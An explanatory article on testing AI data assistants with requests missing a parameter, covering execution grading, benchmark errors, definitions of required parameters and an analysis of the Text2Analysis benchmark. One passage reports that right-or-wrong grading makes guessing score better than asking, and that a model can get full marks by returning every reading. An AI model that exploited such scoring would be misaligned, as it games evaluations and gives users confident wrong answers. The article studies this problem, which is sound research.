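# Testing code-writing assistants on data requests with a missing parameter

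## Data requests, the code that answers them, and how that code is graded

A code-writing assistant for data is software that uses a large language model to turn an ordinary-language question about a table or database into a short program that computes the answer. People who cannot program, or would rather not, use such assistants to get figures from sales records, lab results or company accounts. Most tests of these assistants use questions with one expected result and check whether the program computes it. Such tests show little about how an assistant handles a question that omits something the program needs, such as which column to measure or which years to cover. Researchers can test this by deleting a detail from a complete question and observing how the assistant responds.

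### From a question to a result

When a chatbot answers from a document, the model works directly from the text of a passage. To answer from a table, the model writes code, a separate system runs it on the data, and the model puts the output into words. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026), a design study of assistants for company data, therefore calls the model a "translator and summarizer". The assistant in *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at "Text-to-Big SQL"?* (2026) follows a typical sequence, starting by fetching the schema (the layout of the tables and their columns). The model then writes a query, a checker corrects the syntax, the database engine runs the query, and the user gets either data or an error message.

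The code is usually in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, or in Python with pandas, a library for handling tables. Researchers call the SQL task text-to-SQL, and the survey *LLM/Agent-as-Data-Analyst* (2025) treats Python generation as a separate line of work. An SQL query describes the result and leaves the procedure to the database engine, while a pandas script spells out the procedure. Pandas can also read loose files such as spreadsheets, which SQL cannot query without some preparation. In *Benchmarking Text-to-Python against Text-to-SQL*, Hu, Hou and colleagues (2026) treat the two as equivalent for testing, since both are programs that yield an answer when run on data. But they argue that gaps in the question cause more problems for Python, because the script has to specify details, such as how to treat empty cells, that a database handles by built-in rules.

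### One table, two questions, three answers

Suppose a car dealer keeps a table called `sales`, with one row per sale, and every row is from 2023.

| brand | revenue | units |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 4 |
| A | 35 | 3 |
| A | 30 | 3 |
| B | 20 | 5 |
| B | 20 | 5 |
| B | 20 | 5 |
| B | 20 | 5 |
| C | 60 | 2 |

The dealer asks: "Which brand had the highest total revenue in 2023?" An assistant might write this SQL:

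```sql
SELECT brand FROM sales
GROUP BY brand
ORDER BY SUM(revenue) DESC
LIMIT 1;
```

The query groups the rows by brand, adds up each brand's revenue, sorts the brands by total from largest to smallest, and keeps the top one. It returns A, whose total is 105, compared with 80 for B and 60 for C.

To write that query, the assistant had to take several values from the question: the column to measure (revenue), the way to aggregate it (a sum) and the time range (2023, which covers the whole table). A *parameter* is a value that the program needs from the request. A *complete request*, like the dealer's question, states every detail needed to determine a single answer. An *incomplete request* lacks at least one of these details. "Which brand did best in 2023?" is incomplete because it gives neither the column nor the aggregation. *Text2Analysis* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), an early benchmark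 built partly by removing parameters from questions about tables, used a similar pair of requests about car brands.

Here are three pandas programs that an assistant could write for the incomplete request, with the output of each:

```python
sales.groupby("brand")["revenue"].sum().idxmax()    # A
sales.groupby("brand")["units"].sum().idxmax()      # B
sales.groupby("brand")["revenue"].mean().idxmax()   # C
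```

Brand A leads on total revenue. Brand B leads on cars sold, with 20 units against 10 and 2. Brand C leads on average sale, with 60 from its single sale against 35 for A and 20 for B. All three programs run without an error or a warning, and each returns one brand name. If the dealer meant units and the assistant summed revenue, the dealer reads "A" and has no reason to doubt it. The syntax checker doesn't catch the mistake either, because code that uses the wrong column is still valid.

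Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, accordingly regard a query that fails as the safe case, since the user can see the failure. The danger lies in a query that runs and returns a plausible number for some other question. Their example of the stakes comes from economics. An influential study reported that high public debt slows growth, having averaged growth within each country first and then across countries, so that a country with one high-debt year weighed as much as a country with many. With corrected data and every year counted equally, growth in the high-debt countries came out at 2.2% a year instead of −0.1%. (Part of that change is due to the corrected data, so the averaging does not account for all of it.)

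### Grading by execution

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, each normally paired with a *reference answer*, the code or result that the grader compares with a model's output. A human annotator usually writes the reference code, which the literature often calls the "gold" query. Comparing the model's code with the reference code as text works badly because the same computation can be written in many ways. The SQL query above and the first pandas line share almost no words, but they return the same brand. *Grading by execution* avoids this problem by running both programs on the same data and comparing the results. According to *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026), this is now the dominant method in text-to-SQL benchmarks.

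The usual rule, as stated in *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025), gives the model a score of 1 if the two result tables contain the same rows and 0 otherwise. Graders allow some differences in form. For example, He and colleagues round numbers to two decimal places and ignore the order of rows unless the task involves sorting.

The *pass rate* is the share of questions on which the model's result matches the reference, but benchmarks differ on the denominator. If the model's code runs on 70 of 100 questions and returns the right result on 28, the pass rate over all questions is 28%. He et al. divide by the number of programs that ran, which would give 40%, and report separately how many ran.

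Two programs can return the same answer without computing the same thing. If brand C's one sale had been worth 30 instead of 60, brand A would lead on both average and total revenue, and a model that wrongly computed the average would pass. Klopfenstein and colleagues found such a case in BIRD, a widely used text-to-SQL benchmark. The question asks how many male patients with a certain diagnosis stayed out of hospital. One query counts examinations and the other counts patients, but both return 2 on BIRD's test data. They built a tool that searches for a small database on which two queries disagree. Under this stricter check, the accuracy of ten text-to-SQL methods on BIRD fell by 11.3% to 14.2%. Some of the drop came from errors in the reference queries, which the search also exposed.

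Wrong references are common. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, had SQL experts audit two benchmarks with the help of an AI reviewer. They found errors in 52.8% of the examples in BIRD Mini-Dev, an official subset of BIRD, and in 62.8% of the 121 examples they could check in the newer Spider 2.0-Snow. In one example, the question is about grades 1 through 12, but the reference uses a column that includes kindergarten. They counted four kinds of error, including ambiguous questions, so some of these "errors" are requests with no single right answer. Correcting the errors in a sample of 100 BIRD questions raised one system's score from 62% to 81% and moved it from seventh place to first.

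### Why a lucky guess pays

If a benchmark includes the question "Which brand did best in 2023?" with A as the reference answer, a model that assumes "best" means revenue scores 1. A model that assumes it means units scores 0, though that reading is just as defensible. A model that asks the dealer which of the two is meant also scores 0, because its reply contains no result to compare.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that under right-or-wrong grading, guessing never has a lower expected score than asking for clarification. Asking scores zero, while a guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*. A model that picks at random among the three readings of the dealer's question therefore scores a third of a point on average. If a wrong answer instead loses *L* points and asking still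 scores zero, the expected score of a guess is *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*, which is positive only when *p* is above *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of one point, the threshold is one half, and the random pick loses a third of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues give an example from SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong, but still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

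The people who write data benchmarks settle ambiguous questions by habit, and a model can score well by sharing that habit. One BIRD question asks how many accounts in North Bohemia have made a transaction with a partner bank called AB. BIRD's reference query counts an account once for every matching row and returns 2,260. Counting each account only once gives 55, which BIRD marks as wrong. Xu and colleagues collected 79 BIRD questions that have two valid readings with different answers. On these questions, four current models, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, scored 25% when graded against BIRD's references and 57% when either reading was accepted.

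Two studies measured how much unstated details lower accuracy across a whole benchmark. On BIRD questions that Xu and colleagues had set aside for testing, the same four models were right 49% to 74% of the time from the original wording and 96% to 100% of the time from an exact description of the reference query. Missing information accounts for at most that gap, because the description also specifies trivial details such as which columns to print. Hu and colleagues let a model ask about whatever seemed unclear and had a second model, which could see the reference solution, answer in words. The accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max rose from 63% to 73% in Python and from 63% to 80% in SQL. An ordinary user wouldn't know the solution, so their replies might help less. Both results still indicate that much of the trouble lies in the request and relatively little in the model's ability to write code.

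A model can earn credit for asking a question only if someone answers it. Having people do this over thousands of test conversations is impractical, so benchmarks use a *simulated user*, a program (usually another language model) that answers the tested model's questions from the hidden complete request or its code. *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) attaches to each gap it plants the fragment of reference SQL that fills it, and its simulated user draws on that fragment when the model asks. A simulated user that can see the solution sometimes reveals more than the question called for, and the tested model then gets credit for information it never sought. To limit this leakage, the simulated user in *BIRD-INTERACT* sorts each question into one of three categories before replying: questions about a planted gap, other reasonable questions about the task, and attempts to extract the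 answer, which it refuses.

Once the exchange is over, the grader can run the final code as usual. In *ARCS* (2026), a benchmark of this type, the final result has to match the query the user intended, and a separate figure measures how much text the simulated user had to read and write. Extra columns do not count against the model. The model can therefore get full marks without asking a question by returning one table that covers every valid reading, which adds nothing to the user's text count.

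### The deletion test in four steps

Questions that people write naturally can be incomplete in ways nobody has catalogued, so the tester has to argue about what is missing. Deleting a detail from a question avoids this dispute, at least at first, because the tester knows what was removed and still has the original.

1. **Take a complete request.** The tester starts from a question with a known reference answer, such as "Which brand had the highest total revenue in 2023?", for which the answer is A.
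2. **Delete a detail.** "Which brand had the highest total in 2023?" drops only the column, and leaves A (by revenue) and B (by units) in play. "Which brand did best in 2023?" drops the aggregation as well and lets in C.
3. **Give the model the rest.** The model receives the shortened question and the table, but never the original. If the test allows questions, the simulated user holds the original and answers from it.
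4. **Classify and grade the reply.** The model may ask for the missing detail, fill it in and state the assumption, or fill it in silently. Where the reply contains code, the grader runs it and compares the result with the original reference answer or with a wider set of accepted answers. For "Which brand did best in 2023?", a reply of "B" fails against the original reference and passes against a set that includes the leader by units.

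## When a missing detail is a required parameter

The deletion test works only if the deleted detail was needed to answer the question, which isn't always the case. If the words "in 2023" are deleted from the dealer's question, the only sensible answer is still brand A, because every sale in the table is from 2023. A tester would be wrong to mark a model down for guessing if it answers "A" without asking.

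A missing detail is a *required parameter* if several programs fit the request without it, those programs return different results on the data at hand, and neither the context nor an accepted convention determines which one to use. The context includes the table, its documentation and the conversation so far.

Let *R*(*q*) be the set of different results returned by all the programs that still fit a request *q* after context and convention have ruled out what they can. The request is complete if *R*(*q*) has exactly one member. A parameter is required if deleting it takes *R* from one member to more than one. For the dealer's full question and its two shortened versions, *R* is {A}, {A, B} and {A, B, C} respectively. *R* depends on the data, so deleting the same parameter can make a request incomplete on one table and change nothing on another.

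### Removing a premise

Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RealFin*, give a formal version of the same idea. They built a benchmark of exam-style finance questions in English and Chinese, and removed conditions from some of them by hand. In their account, a complete question states premises *P*₁ to *P*ₙ that together imply a single conclusion *C*:

(*P*₁ and *P*₂ and … and *P*ₙ) ⇒ *C*

The annotators remove one or more premises that *C* depends on. The remaining premises must be coherent, meaning that at least one consistent reading makes them all true. They must also leave the conclusion open, meaning that at least two consistent readings lead to different conclusions. To help avoid removing incidental details, the annotators tag each removed premise as numerical, regulatory, temporal or about which professional standard applies.

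The dealer asks the program to add up revenue for the rows from 2023. Together, this request and the contents of the table imply A. If the dealer doesn't specify revenue, the measure could also be units, which would imply B. Both readings are consistent with the rest of what the dealer says.

*Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a shorter definition for mathematics problems: a premise is essential if the problem has exactly one valid answer with it, and either none or more than one without it. For example, if we know only that Janet had some eggs and ate one, we can't calculate how many are left. A model can get stuck on that problem, but not on a data request with a missing column, because every way of filling the gap returns a result.

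Dai and colleagues point out that a correct answer to a shortened question shows only that the model's assumption matched the reference answer kept from the original question. One of their questions asks what an auditor should do after finding a misstatement caused by fraud, but doesn't name the auditing standard. When asked in English, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-mini chose the two options in the reference answer. The paper attributes this to an unstated assumption about the standard. When asked in Chinese, it chose all four options.

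GPT-5.1-mini scored 81% on the English questions overall with all conditions present and 89% with conditions removed. Dai and colleagues attribute such gains to guesses that happen to match the reference answer. Some of the gain may instead come from shortened questions that can still be answered, since at least one of their published examples of an incomplete question has a definite answer. That question is at what level a partnership must pay tax to qualify for pass-through taxation, which the definition of pass-through taxation settles. Two annotators had cross-checked the shortened questions for this fault. The formal conditions for incompleteness are sound, but a given question may still fail to meet them.

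### Gaps that call for a different response

An *optional parameter* has a standard default that a program can use without surprising anyone. The parameter can still affect the result. For example, a forecast has a wider band around it at a 99% confidence level than at a 90% level. Because analysts have usual values for confidence levels and *p*-values, He and colleagues did not delete them. They also kept filter conditions, because a program can run without the filter. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) give an example in *LHAW*, a method for removing information from the instructions given to AI agents. Cutting the age range from "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" leaves a complete request for all users, although that is no longer what the user originally wanted.

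A detail missing from the request may also be available elsewhere. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025), which tests whether models can pick the right question to ask, counts a value as known if the problem states it or if it follows from what the problem states. The same rule works for tables. If the dealer's table had no `units` column, "Which brand had the highest total?" could only be about revenue. If the dealer had just said "let's look at revenue", the conversation would supply the column.

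With a *vague term*, the detail is there but has several readings. Two examples from He and colleagues are a question about "price" when the table has both a `UnitPrice` and a `TotalPrice` column, and a request to filter for "young people", which has no agreed age limit. Li and colleagues place vagueness and underspecification at different stages. Vagueness arises when a reader translates the words into a formal problem, because several translations are possible and each has a solution. Underspecification arises afterwards, when the formal problem is fixed but lacks a value needed to solve it.

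That line is hard to draw for data requests. Ding, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AMBISQL*, a system that asks users to clarify database questions, put "oldest user" in the category of questions that don't determine a column, because it could refer to age or registration date. But one could equally call "oldest" a vague word. The dealer's "did best" also fits both descriptions, since it is a vague phrase and is what remains after someone deletes "highest total revenue". A tester who made the deletion at least knows which detail is missing. Whether a detail is deleted or replaced with a vague phrase may also affect scores. Pu and colleagues observed that agents often made confident wrong assumptions when a phrase such as "the file" replaced a detail, whereas deleting it outright could make the gap easier to notice.

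An *unclear task* doesn't specify what to compute, so filling in a value isn't enough to fix it. "How do I get more profit?" states an aim, but naming a column would not turn it into a program. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) draws the same distinction in mathematics, between a missing goal and a missing premise. A problem that says only that a bicycle is traveling at 20 feet per minute has a missing goal, so the solver doesn't know what kind of answer to look for. With a missing premise, the solver knows what to find but can't determine its value.

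Finally, a request can be complete and still have no answer in the data. A user might ask "Which brand made the highest total profit in 2023?" when the dealer's table has no costs. The assistant should then tell the user that the data is missing, since clarifying the request won't produce the costs. *Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (Gomm, de Rijke and Hulsebos, 2026), a survey of systems that answer questions from collections of tables, treats sufficient specification and sufficient data as separate requirements. *ODUTQA-MDC* (2026), a dataset of underspecified table questions, has separate labels for a required detail that the question omits, a value that the database doesn't contain, and a combination of valid values that doesn't occur in the database. It classifies all three as "underspecification", so a single detection score across them would mix gaps in the request with gaps in the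 data. Some apparent gaps in the data are only differences in how a value is written. Ding and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about "New York City" when the database has "NYC".

### Which omissions a system can resolve

"Accepted convention" is the hardest part of the definition to apply. *Are We Asking the Right Questions?* (Gomm, Wolff and Hulsebos, 2025) approaches it through the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. On this view, a user who leaves something out may be relying on the system to fill it in. The paper calls a query *cooperative* if it gives enough information, outright or through reasonable inference, for a system to identify at least one valid combination of data and procedure. "What is the average summer temperature in Copenhagen?" is cooperative, although it leaves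 open which years to use and when summer starts. "What is the average temperature?" is uncooperative, because it names no place and no convention supplies one.

The paper describes two kinds of reasonable inference. A near-universal convention may supply the missing detail, as when "highest mountain" means the highest in the world. Or the user may be leaving the system to choose among a few sensible options. For example, someone who asks about the "relationship between" two columns might accept either a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, or a Spearman correlation, which compares rankings.

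The second kind is hard to classify using the definition of a required parameter. The two correlations usually differ, so the request is incomplete if judged by the number of possible results. Gomm and colleagues treat it as ambiguous but still cooperative, so a system may pick either measure. A test that gives credit only for asking would penalize a system that picked one. "Which brand did best in 2023?" could be missing a required parameter or leaving the choice to the assistant. Gomm and colleagues' instructions for classifying queries list the metric for "best" as a choice that can materially change the result, which rules out classifying the query as unambiguous. But the dealer's table has only a few sensible metrics, and a dealer might be happy to let the assistant choose. We can't tell from the wording alone whether a user delegated the choice or forgot to make it. In a deletion test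 the user did neither, because the tester removed the words.

The rules are most detailed for missing time frames. An assistant can safely use the latest data to answer a query about a current state, such as the number of hospitals in a country, and Gomm and colleagues count such a query as sufficiently specified. "What was the stock price of Apple?" has no safe default because it refers to an unspecified past moment. The tense often determines whether an assistant can assume the latest data, as it can for "What is the population of…?" but not for "What was the population of…?" Questions about records, such as who has won the most Oscars, cover all time by default. Questions about fixed facts, such as the year the Eiffel Tower was completed, need no time frame.

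Gomm and colleagues then had a language model apply these rules to 15 datasets used to test question answering over tables, text-to-SQL and data analysis, with up to 500 queries from each. Only a small fraction of the queries were unambiguous, especially in benchmarks of complex analysis, where many queries stated the procedure but not exactly which data to use. The datasets mixed unambiguous, resolvable and unresolvable queries without labels to distinguish them. Most accepted only one answer, so an answer based on a defensible reading can be marked wrong, as in BIRD. The 2026 survey by Gomm and colleagues used the same judging method on a partly different set of benchmarks. More than half of the questions were insufficiently specified in every benchmark except NQ-Tables (31.6%) and FeTaQA (47.4%), both of which use Wikipedia tables.

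These shares overstate the problem for an assistant that already has the right table. The judging model assessed each question from the position of a researcher with access to every table in the world and nobody to ask. By that standard, a question about the "highest-paid employees" fails because it names no company, but it would be fine if the user had just opened the company's payroll. The 2025 paper acknowledges that a fixed database supplies much of this context.

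The check on the judging model was also fairly lenient. An expert reviewed its labels for 148 queries and corrected the errors, and seeing the model's label first makes agreement more likely. Agreement between the original and corrected labels was 0.87, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Gomm and colleagues chose this procedure because independent annotators in early trials often disagreed, since their knowledge of the subject differed. That is a problem for any definition that relies on convention. If a dealership always ranks brands by units sold, its staff won't notice that "Which brand did best?" leaves out the measure, but an outsider will.

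In a deletion test, the tester can't assume that a question from an existing benchmark is complete. If the question already lacks a time frame and the tester deletes the column from it, two details are missing and the tester knows about only one.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case for reading a direct answer as a guess has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The complete request needed the detail to fix one result.
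2. After the deletion, nothing available to the model supplies the detail.
3. So a model that answers directly has guessed.

The question "Which brand had the highest total revenue?" doesn't specify a year, but the table covers only 2023, so the answer is brand A with or without a filter for that year. The first premise is therefore false for this table, and the conclusion does not follow.

Suppose the dealer now adds a `year` column and the sales from 2022, when A took in 10 and B took in 50. For 2023 alone the answer is still A, but over both years B leads by 130 to 115. Whether the request is now incomplete depends on whose rule applies. He and colleagues would drop the filter and treat the question as one about all rows, and the age-range example from Pu and colleagues supports the same reading. The rules of Gomm and colleagues could support either reading. The past tense with no time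 frame suggests an ambiguous query, but "highest total" resembles the questions about records that cover all time. A tester who deletes a year from a question about a multi-year table needs to say which convention applies before calling "B" a guess.

The question "Which brand had the highest revenue?" doesn't specify whether to add, average or take the largest value. If the table has one row per brand, with yearly revenue of 105 for A, 80 for B and 60 for C, all three methods return A. On the original eight-row table, the question has two possible answers, because A has the highest sum and C has the highest average. A fixed list of essential parameters can't account for this, because whether the aggregation method matters depends on the rows.

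Even when the answer doesn't depend on a guess, the code may still contain one. If the dealer later adds a second row of 60 for C, a script that sums will put C first with 120, and a script that averages will keep A first with 105. This doesn't matter for a one-off question, but if someone saves the script and runs it every month, the aggregation is a required parameter from the start. A test of such scripts would have to compare them on more than the current data.

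The dealer's original question doesn't say what to do if two brands tie for the lead. It still counts as complete because A leads by 105 to 80. If B's sales had also been 105, a program could return both brands or just one, and the SQL query with `LIMIT 1` would return one of them, with no guarantee which. The request would then be incomplete even though nobody had removed anything from it. Every request leaves out countless rules like this, and it counts as complete only because the data doesn't make them necessary.

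In database theory, each way of filling in a table's empty cells gives a *possible world*. As *Independence Under Incomplete Information* (2025) explains, a *certain* answer holds in every possible world and a *possible* answer holds in at least one. The same terms can describe gaps in a request. In all three cases, on the tables without the added 2022 sales or the tie, A is the certain answer, so a model can give it directly without guessing. For "Which brand did best in 2023?", A, B and C are possible answers and none is certain.

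The parallel with databases is limited because a column determines which values could fill an empty cell, while no such list exists for "did best". Total revenue, units sold and average sale are all defensible readings, but someone could also propose the largest single sale, or growth over the previous year if the table had it. The tester has to draw up the list, and as it grows, the share of requests with a certain answer falls from almost all to almost none. The first premise therefore depends on which readings the tester includes.

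The second premise can fail when the remaining words hint at the deleted detail. "Which brand sold the most in 2023?" names no column, but "sold the most" suggests units. A model that answers "B" has used evidence in the request, even if the original question was about revenue and the reference answer is A.

When both premises hold, the answer is a guess, but only in the sense that the request and its context do not single it out. It may still be right, and may even be likely to be right. A model trained on thousands of sales reports could correctly predict that most people who ask which brand did best mean revenue. But a habit shared by most users is weaker than a convention, and a dealer who meant units still gets the wrong brand.

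## Text2Analysis: removing parameters from questions about tables

Xinyi He and colleagues, based at Xi'an Jiaotong University and Microsoft, released Text2Analysis in December 2023 and presented it at AAAI 2024, a large academic AI conference. Most table benchmarks of the time covered only operations that SQL can express. The team wanted to test incomplete requests and also to cover more of an analyst's work, such as forecasts and charts. These tasks have many settings, and the team expected that users would rarely specify them all. The benchmark has 2,249 requests on 347 tables, and each request comes with Python code and its result.

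### Four kinds of task

The requests fall into four groups:

- **Basic operations** (355 requests) filter, group, sort and add up rows, as in the car dealer's question. The code uses pandas.
- **Insights** (689) ask whether the data shows a pattern, such as a trend, an outlier or one value far above the rest. He and colleagues wrote their own functions to detect seven such patterns.
- **Forecasting** (273) predicts future values with Prophet or Greykite, two forecasting libraries.
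- **Charts** (1,109) use Matplotlib, a common Python plotting library.

These counts add up to 2,426, presumably because some requests combine two tasks, such as a forecast and a chart of it.

Nine experienced data analysts collected real tables and questions and wrote code for them, starting from a language model's draft. For other requests, GPT-4 read existing code and wrote a matching question, or a model wrote requests for charts from an existing collection. A model also produced examples for new tables by imitating finished ones. Many of the complete requests therefore describe code that already existed. This is useful for a test that removes parameters, because the tester knows which value in the code each phrase of the question stands for, but such questions may include more detail than a person would give.

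### Which parameters can go missing

He et al. define a missing parameter based on the code. For each task, they listed the values that functions in the chosen libraries need, combined the lists where libraries differ, and kept the essential values. This left eight removable parameters. The examples below are theirs, some of them shortened.

| Task | Complete request | Parameter removed | Incomplete request |
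|---|---|---|---|
| Basic operations | "Which brand has the highest total sales in 2023?" | Column to measure | "Which brand had the best overall in 2023?" |
| | | Aggregation | "Which brand has the highest sales in 2023?" |
| Insights | "Does total increase over time?" | Column to examine | "Is there an increase over time?" |
| Forecasting | "Forecast the cost data of different brands … in 2012" | Column to forecast | "What will be for different categories and models of cars in 2012?" |
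| | | Number or frequency of steps | "What will be the sales and cost data of different brands …?" |
| Charts | "create a bar chart" showing "the Frequency field for the HH field" | Chart type | "create a chart to visualize the Frequency field …" |
| | | Column for the x-axis | "create a bar chart to visualize the Frequency field" |
| | | Column for the y-axis | "create a bar chart to visualize for the HH field" |

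In five of the eight examples, the incomplete request differs from the complete one only in the missing parameter, but the other three have further changes. One omits the sales column and also replaces "highest total" with "had the best overall", which makes the aggregation unclear too. The forecast request without a column also omits the word "brands", and the one without a time range asks about sales as well as cost. If a model does worse on one of these three requests, the missing parameter may not be the only reason.

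Two of the examples are also ungrammatical. Users are unlikely to type "What will be for different categories and models of cars in 2012?", and the broken grammar makes it clear that a word is missing. "Which brand has the highest sales in 2023?" is grammatical and lacks that clue. A test that mixes the two kinds of question measures the ability to notice a missing parameter under quite different conditions.

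Besides the filters, confidence levels and *p*-values mentioned earlier, Text2Analysis doesn't count three parameters as missing when a user omits them, including the column to group by in basic operations and the type of insight. If a user asks for total revenue without adding "by brand", the program can skip the grouping and return one total, so the request is still complete. Text2Analysis applies the same reasoning to the type of insight, on the grounds that an operation nobody mentions is left out of the code. This is less convincing, because a request for an insight that doesn't say which kind could call for any of the seven functions, so it would be incomplete by the definition of a required parameter used here.

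Text2Analysis treats a missing aggregation as normal usage in insight requests, with a standard default, but as a gap in basic operations, where the aggregation is one of the eight removable parameters. Yet the answer to an insight request such as "Does total increase over time?" also depends on how the program combines several rows from the same month, since a sum and an average can move in opposite directions. The difference may be justified, because analysts have habits for each task, but He and colleagues set the rule once per task and did not test it on each table.

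### The deletion procedure

He and colleagues made incomplete requests from the complete ones they had already collected, in four steps:

1. **Look up the task.** Every complete request already has a task label, which determines the parameters that are candidates for removal.
2. **Name the parameter to remove.** The team specifies it explicitly, so the language model doesn't choose what to delete.
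3. **Rewrite the request.** A language model produces a new version without that parameter, in the tone of an ordinary user.
4. **Attach the accepted outputs.** The team takes code and results that already exist for the same table and makes them the *recommended list*, the set of outputs that count as answers to the incomplete request.

For the dealer's question, "Which brand had the highest total revenue in 2023?", the procedure would start from the label "basic operations". The candidates for removal are the column and the aggregation, but not the year, because it is a filter. If the team chose the column, the model might rewrite the question as "Which brand did best in 2023?", and the accepted outputs would be the analyses of the sales table already on file.

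Cutting words mechanically would leave the rest of the question unchanged, but it tends to produce ungrammatical sentences. A language model can fix the grammar, but it may also make a second detail vague or leave clues to the one it was meant to remove. Both problems appear in the published examples, though some may have come from the people who edited the model's output.

Of the benchmark's 1,417 labels for missing parameters, 964 (68%) are for charts: 368 requests lack the x-axis column, 343 the y-axis column and 253 the chart type. Insights account for 215 labels and forecasting for 182. Basic operations account for only 56 (4%), with 31 requests lacking the column to measure and 25 the aggregation. A single score for incomplete requests on this benchmark would therefore mostly reflect how a model fills in missing chart parameters.

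### Checks on the questions

Whenever the team used a language model to generate material, they annotated and verified at least 100 samples of its output, then revised the instructions and examples. They did this for at least two rounds. These checks improve the instructions but don't catch bad rewrites among the items that nobody sampled.

After the collection was finished, seven data analysis experts assessed a sample of 100 items. They scored each item 1 or 0 on five aspects, and each item got two ratings. The average scores were 0.96 for the request, 0.92 for the task label, 0.93 for the label that records what is missing, 0.89 for the code and 0.88 for the result.

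He and colleagues also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.79. Kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the raters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each gives a 1. Correcting for chance matters when nearly every mark is a 1. Two raters who each gave 1s at random 91% of the time, the overall average here, would still agree on about 84% of items (0.91² + 0.09²). A kappa of 0.79 then corresponds to agreement on about 97% of items, so the experts applied the criteria consistently.

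The 0.93 means that in about 7 of 100 cases the experts thought the label for the missing parameter was wrong. A correct label shows that the request doesn't mention the parameter, but not that the omission leaves more than one answer on that particular table, and He and colleagues report no separate check of this. The 0.88 for results suggests that about one reference result in eight is wrong, so even a model that made no mistakes would be marked wrong on many of those items.

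### Two metrics with different denominators

The *executable code ratio* is the share of all requests for which the model's code runs. The pass rate is the share of the programs that run that also return the correct result. GPT-4's code ran on 69.46% of requests, and its pass rate was 41.01%, so it answered about 28% of all requests correctly. Treating the pass rate as the share of all requests answered correctly would overstate that share by nearly half.

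The choice of denominator also changes how models compare. StarChat-α and StarChat-β, two versions of an open coding assistant, have the same pass rate of 32.88%. But β's code ran far more often, so it answered about 20% of all requests correctly and α about 13%. On insights, CodeGen2.5, another open coding model, had a pass rate of 18.56% against GPT-4's 7.31%. This looks like a clear win for the smaller model until one works out the counts: each of them got 36 of the 689 requests right. CodeGen2.5 produced far fewer programs that ran, which made its denominator smaller. (He and colleagues write that GPT-4 had the highest pass rate on every task, which their own figures for insights contradict.)

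For most tasks the grader compares tables or values and allows some differences in format. For example, it accepts a one-cell table in place of a single number and ignores the names of newly created columns. Comparing chart images would be unreliable, so for charts the model fills in a short record with the x-axis column, the y-axis columns and one of four chart types (line, bar, scatter or pie), and the grader compares that record with the reference. The chart results are therefore the benchmark's most direct measure of how a model fills a gap, because the grader checks the deleted parameter itself.

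When a forecasting request doesn't specify how far ahead to forecast, the grader passes a forecast that covers a shorter or longer period than the reference, as long as one contains the other. Text2Analysis makes no comparable allowance for a request that omits a column.

### What GPT-4 lost with each parameter

Text2Analysis breaks down the results by missing parameter only for GPT-4. The table gives these figures for three of the tasks. The last column is the product of the two percentages, which is the share of all requests answered correctly.

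| Request | Number | Code ran | Pass rate | Correct, of all requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Basic operations**, complete | 299 | 88% | 61% | 54% |
| No column to measure | 31 | 84% | 31% | 26% |
| No aggregation | 25 | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| **Insights**, complete | 474 | 74% | 9% | 7% |
| No column to examine | 215 | 66% | 4% | 3% |
| **Charts**, complete | 145 | 79% | 86% | 68% |
| No chart type | 253 | 80% | 45% | 36% |
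| No x-axis column | 368 | 81% | 61% | 49% |
| No y-axis column | 343 | 79% | 41% | 32% |

The number of complete requests for each task is its total minus the incomplete ones, which assumes that no request has two labels. This assumption seems sound because, with these counts, the four chart pass rates average 54.5%, close to the 54.36% that He and colleagues report for all charts.

Text2Analysis reports that the pass rate for charts fell by "25%" when the measure field was missing. Its bar chart shows a drop of 25 percentage points, from 86% to 61%, when the request lacks the x-axis column. The measure is normally the y-axis column, and without it the pass rate fell by 45 points, to 41%. The "8%" reported for insights is also in percentage points, since the share of programs that ran fell from 74% to 66%. With groups of this size, a gap of 8 points is only slightly larger than chance would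 likely produce.

Chart code ran 79% to 81% of the time in all four groups, whether or not the request was missing a parameter. The missing parameter affected only the results, so a user would have seen no error message about it.

The chart figures also give a rough estimate of how often GPT-4's guess matched an accepted answer. If it handled the rest of each request as well as it handled complete ones, it chose an accepted chart type about 52% of the time (0.45/0.86), an accepted x-axis column 71% of the time and an accepted y-axis column 48%. Picking among four chart types at random would succeed 25% of the time if only one were accepted. The x-axis is probably easier because tables have few columns that suit it. In the paper's sample table of car sales, the year is the obvious choice for the x-axis, while sales, profit and cost are all plausible for the y-axis.

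In basic operations, GPT-4's pass rate halved when either parameter was missing. Of the 31 requests without a column to measure, 26 led to code that ran and 8 to a correct result. Of the 25 without an aggregation, 20 led to code that ran and 6 to a correct result. A fall of 30 points is too large to be due to chance, even in groups this small, but the groups are too small to show which omission does more harm.

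These falls may also not be entirely the effect of deletion, because Text2Analysis compares one group of requests with another rather than each request with its own shortened version. The benchmark has 368 chart requests without an x-axis column and only about 145 complete ones, so most of the incomplete requests can't have a complete partner in the test. If the incomplete requests came from harder tables, part of the drop would have nothing to do with the missing parameter. A paired comparison would have settled this, and it would have been easy to run because every shortened request has an original.

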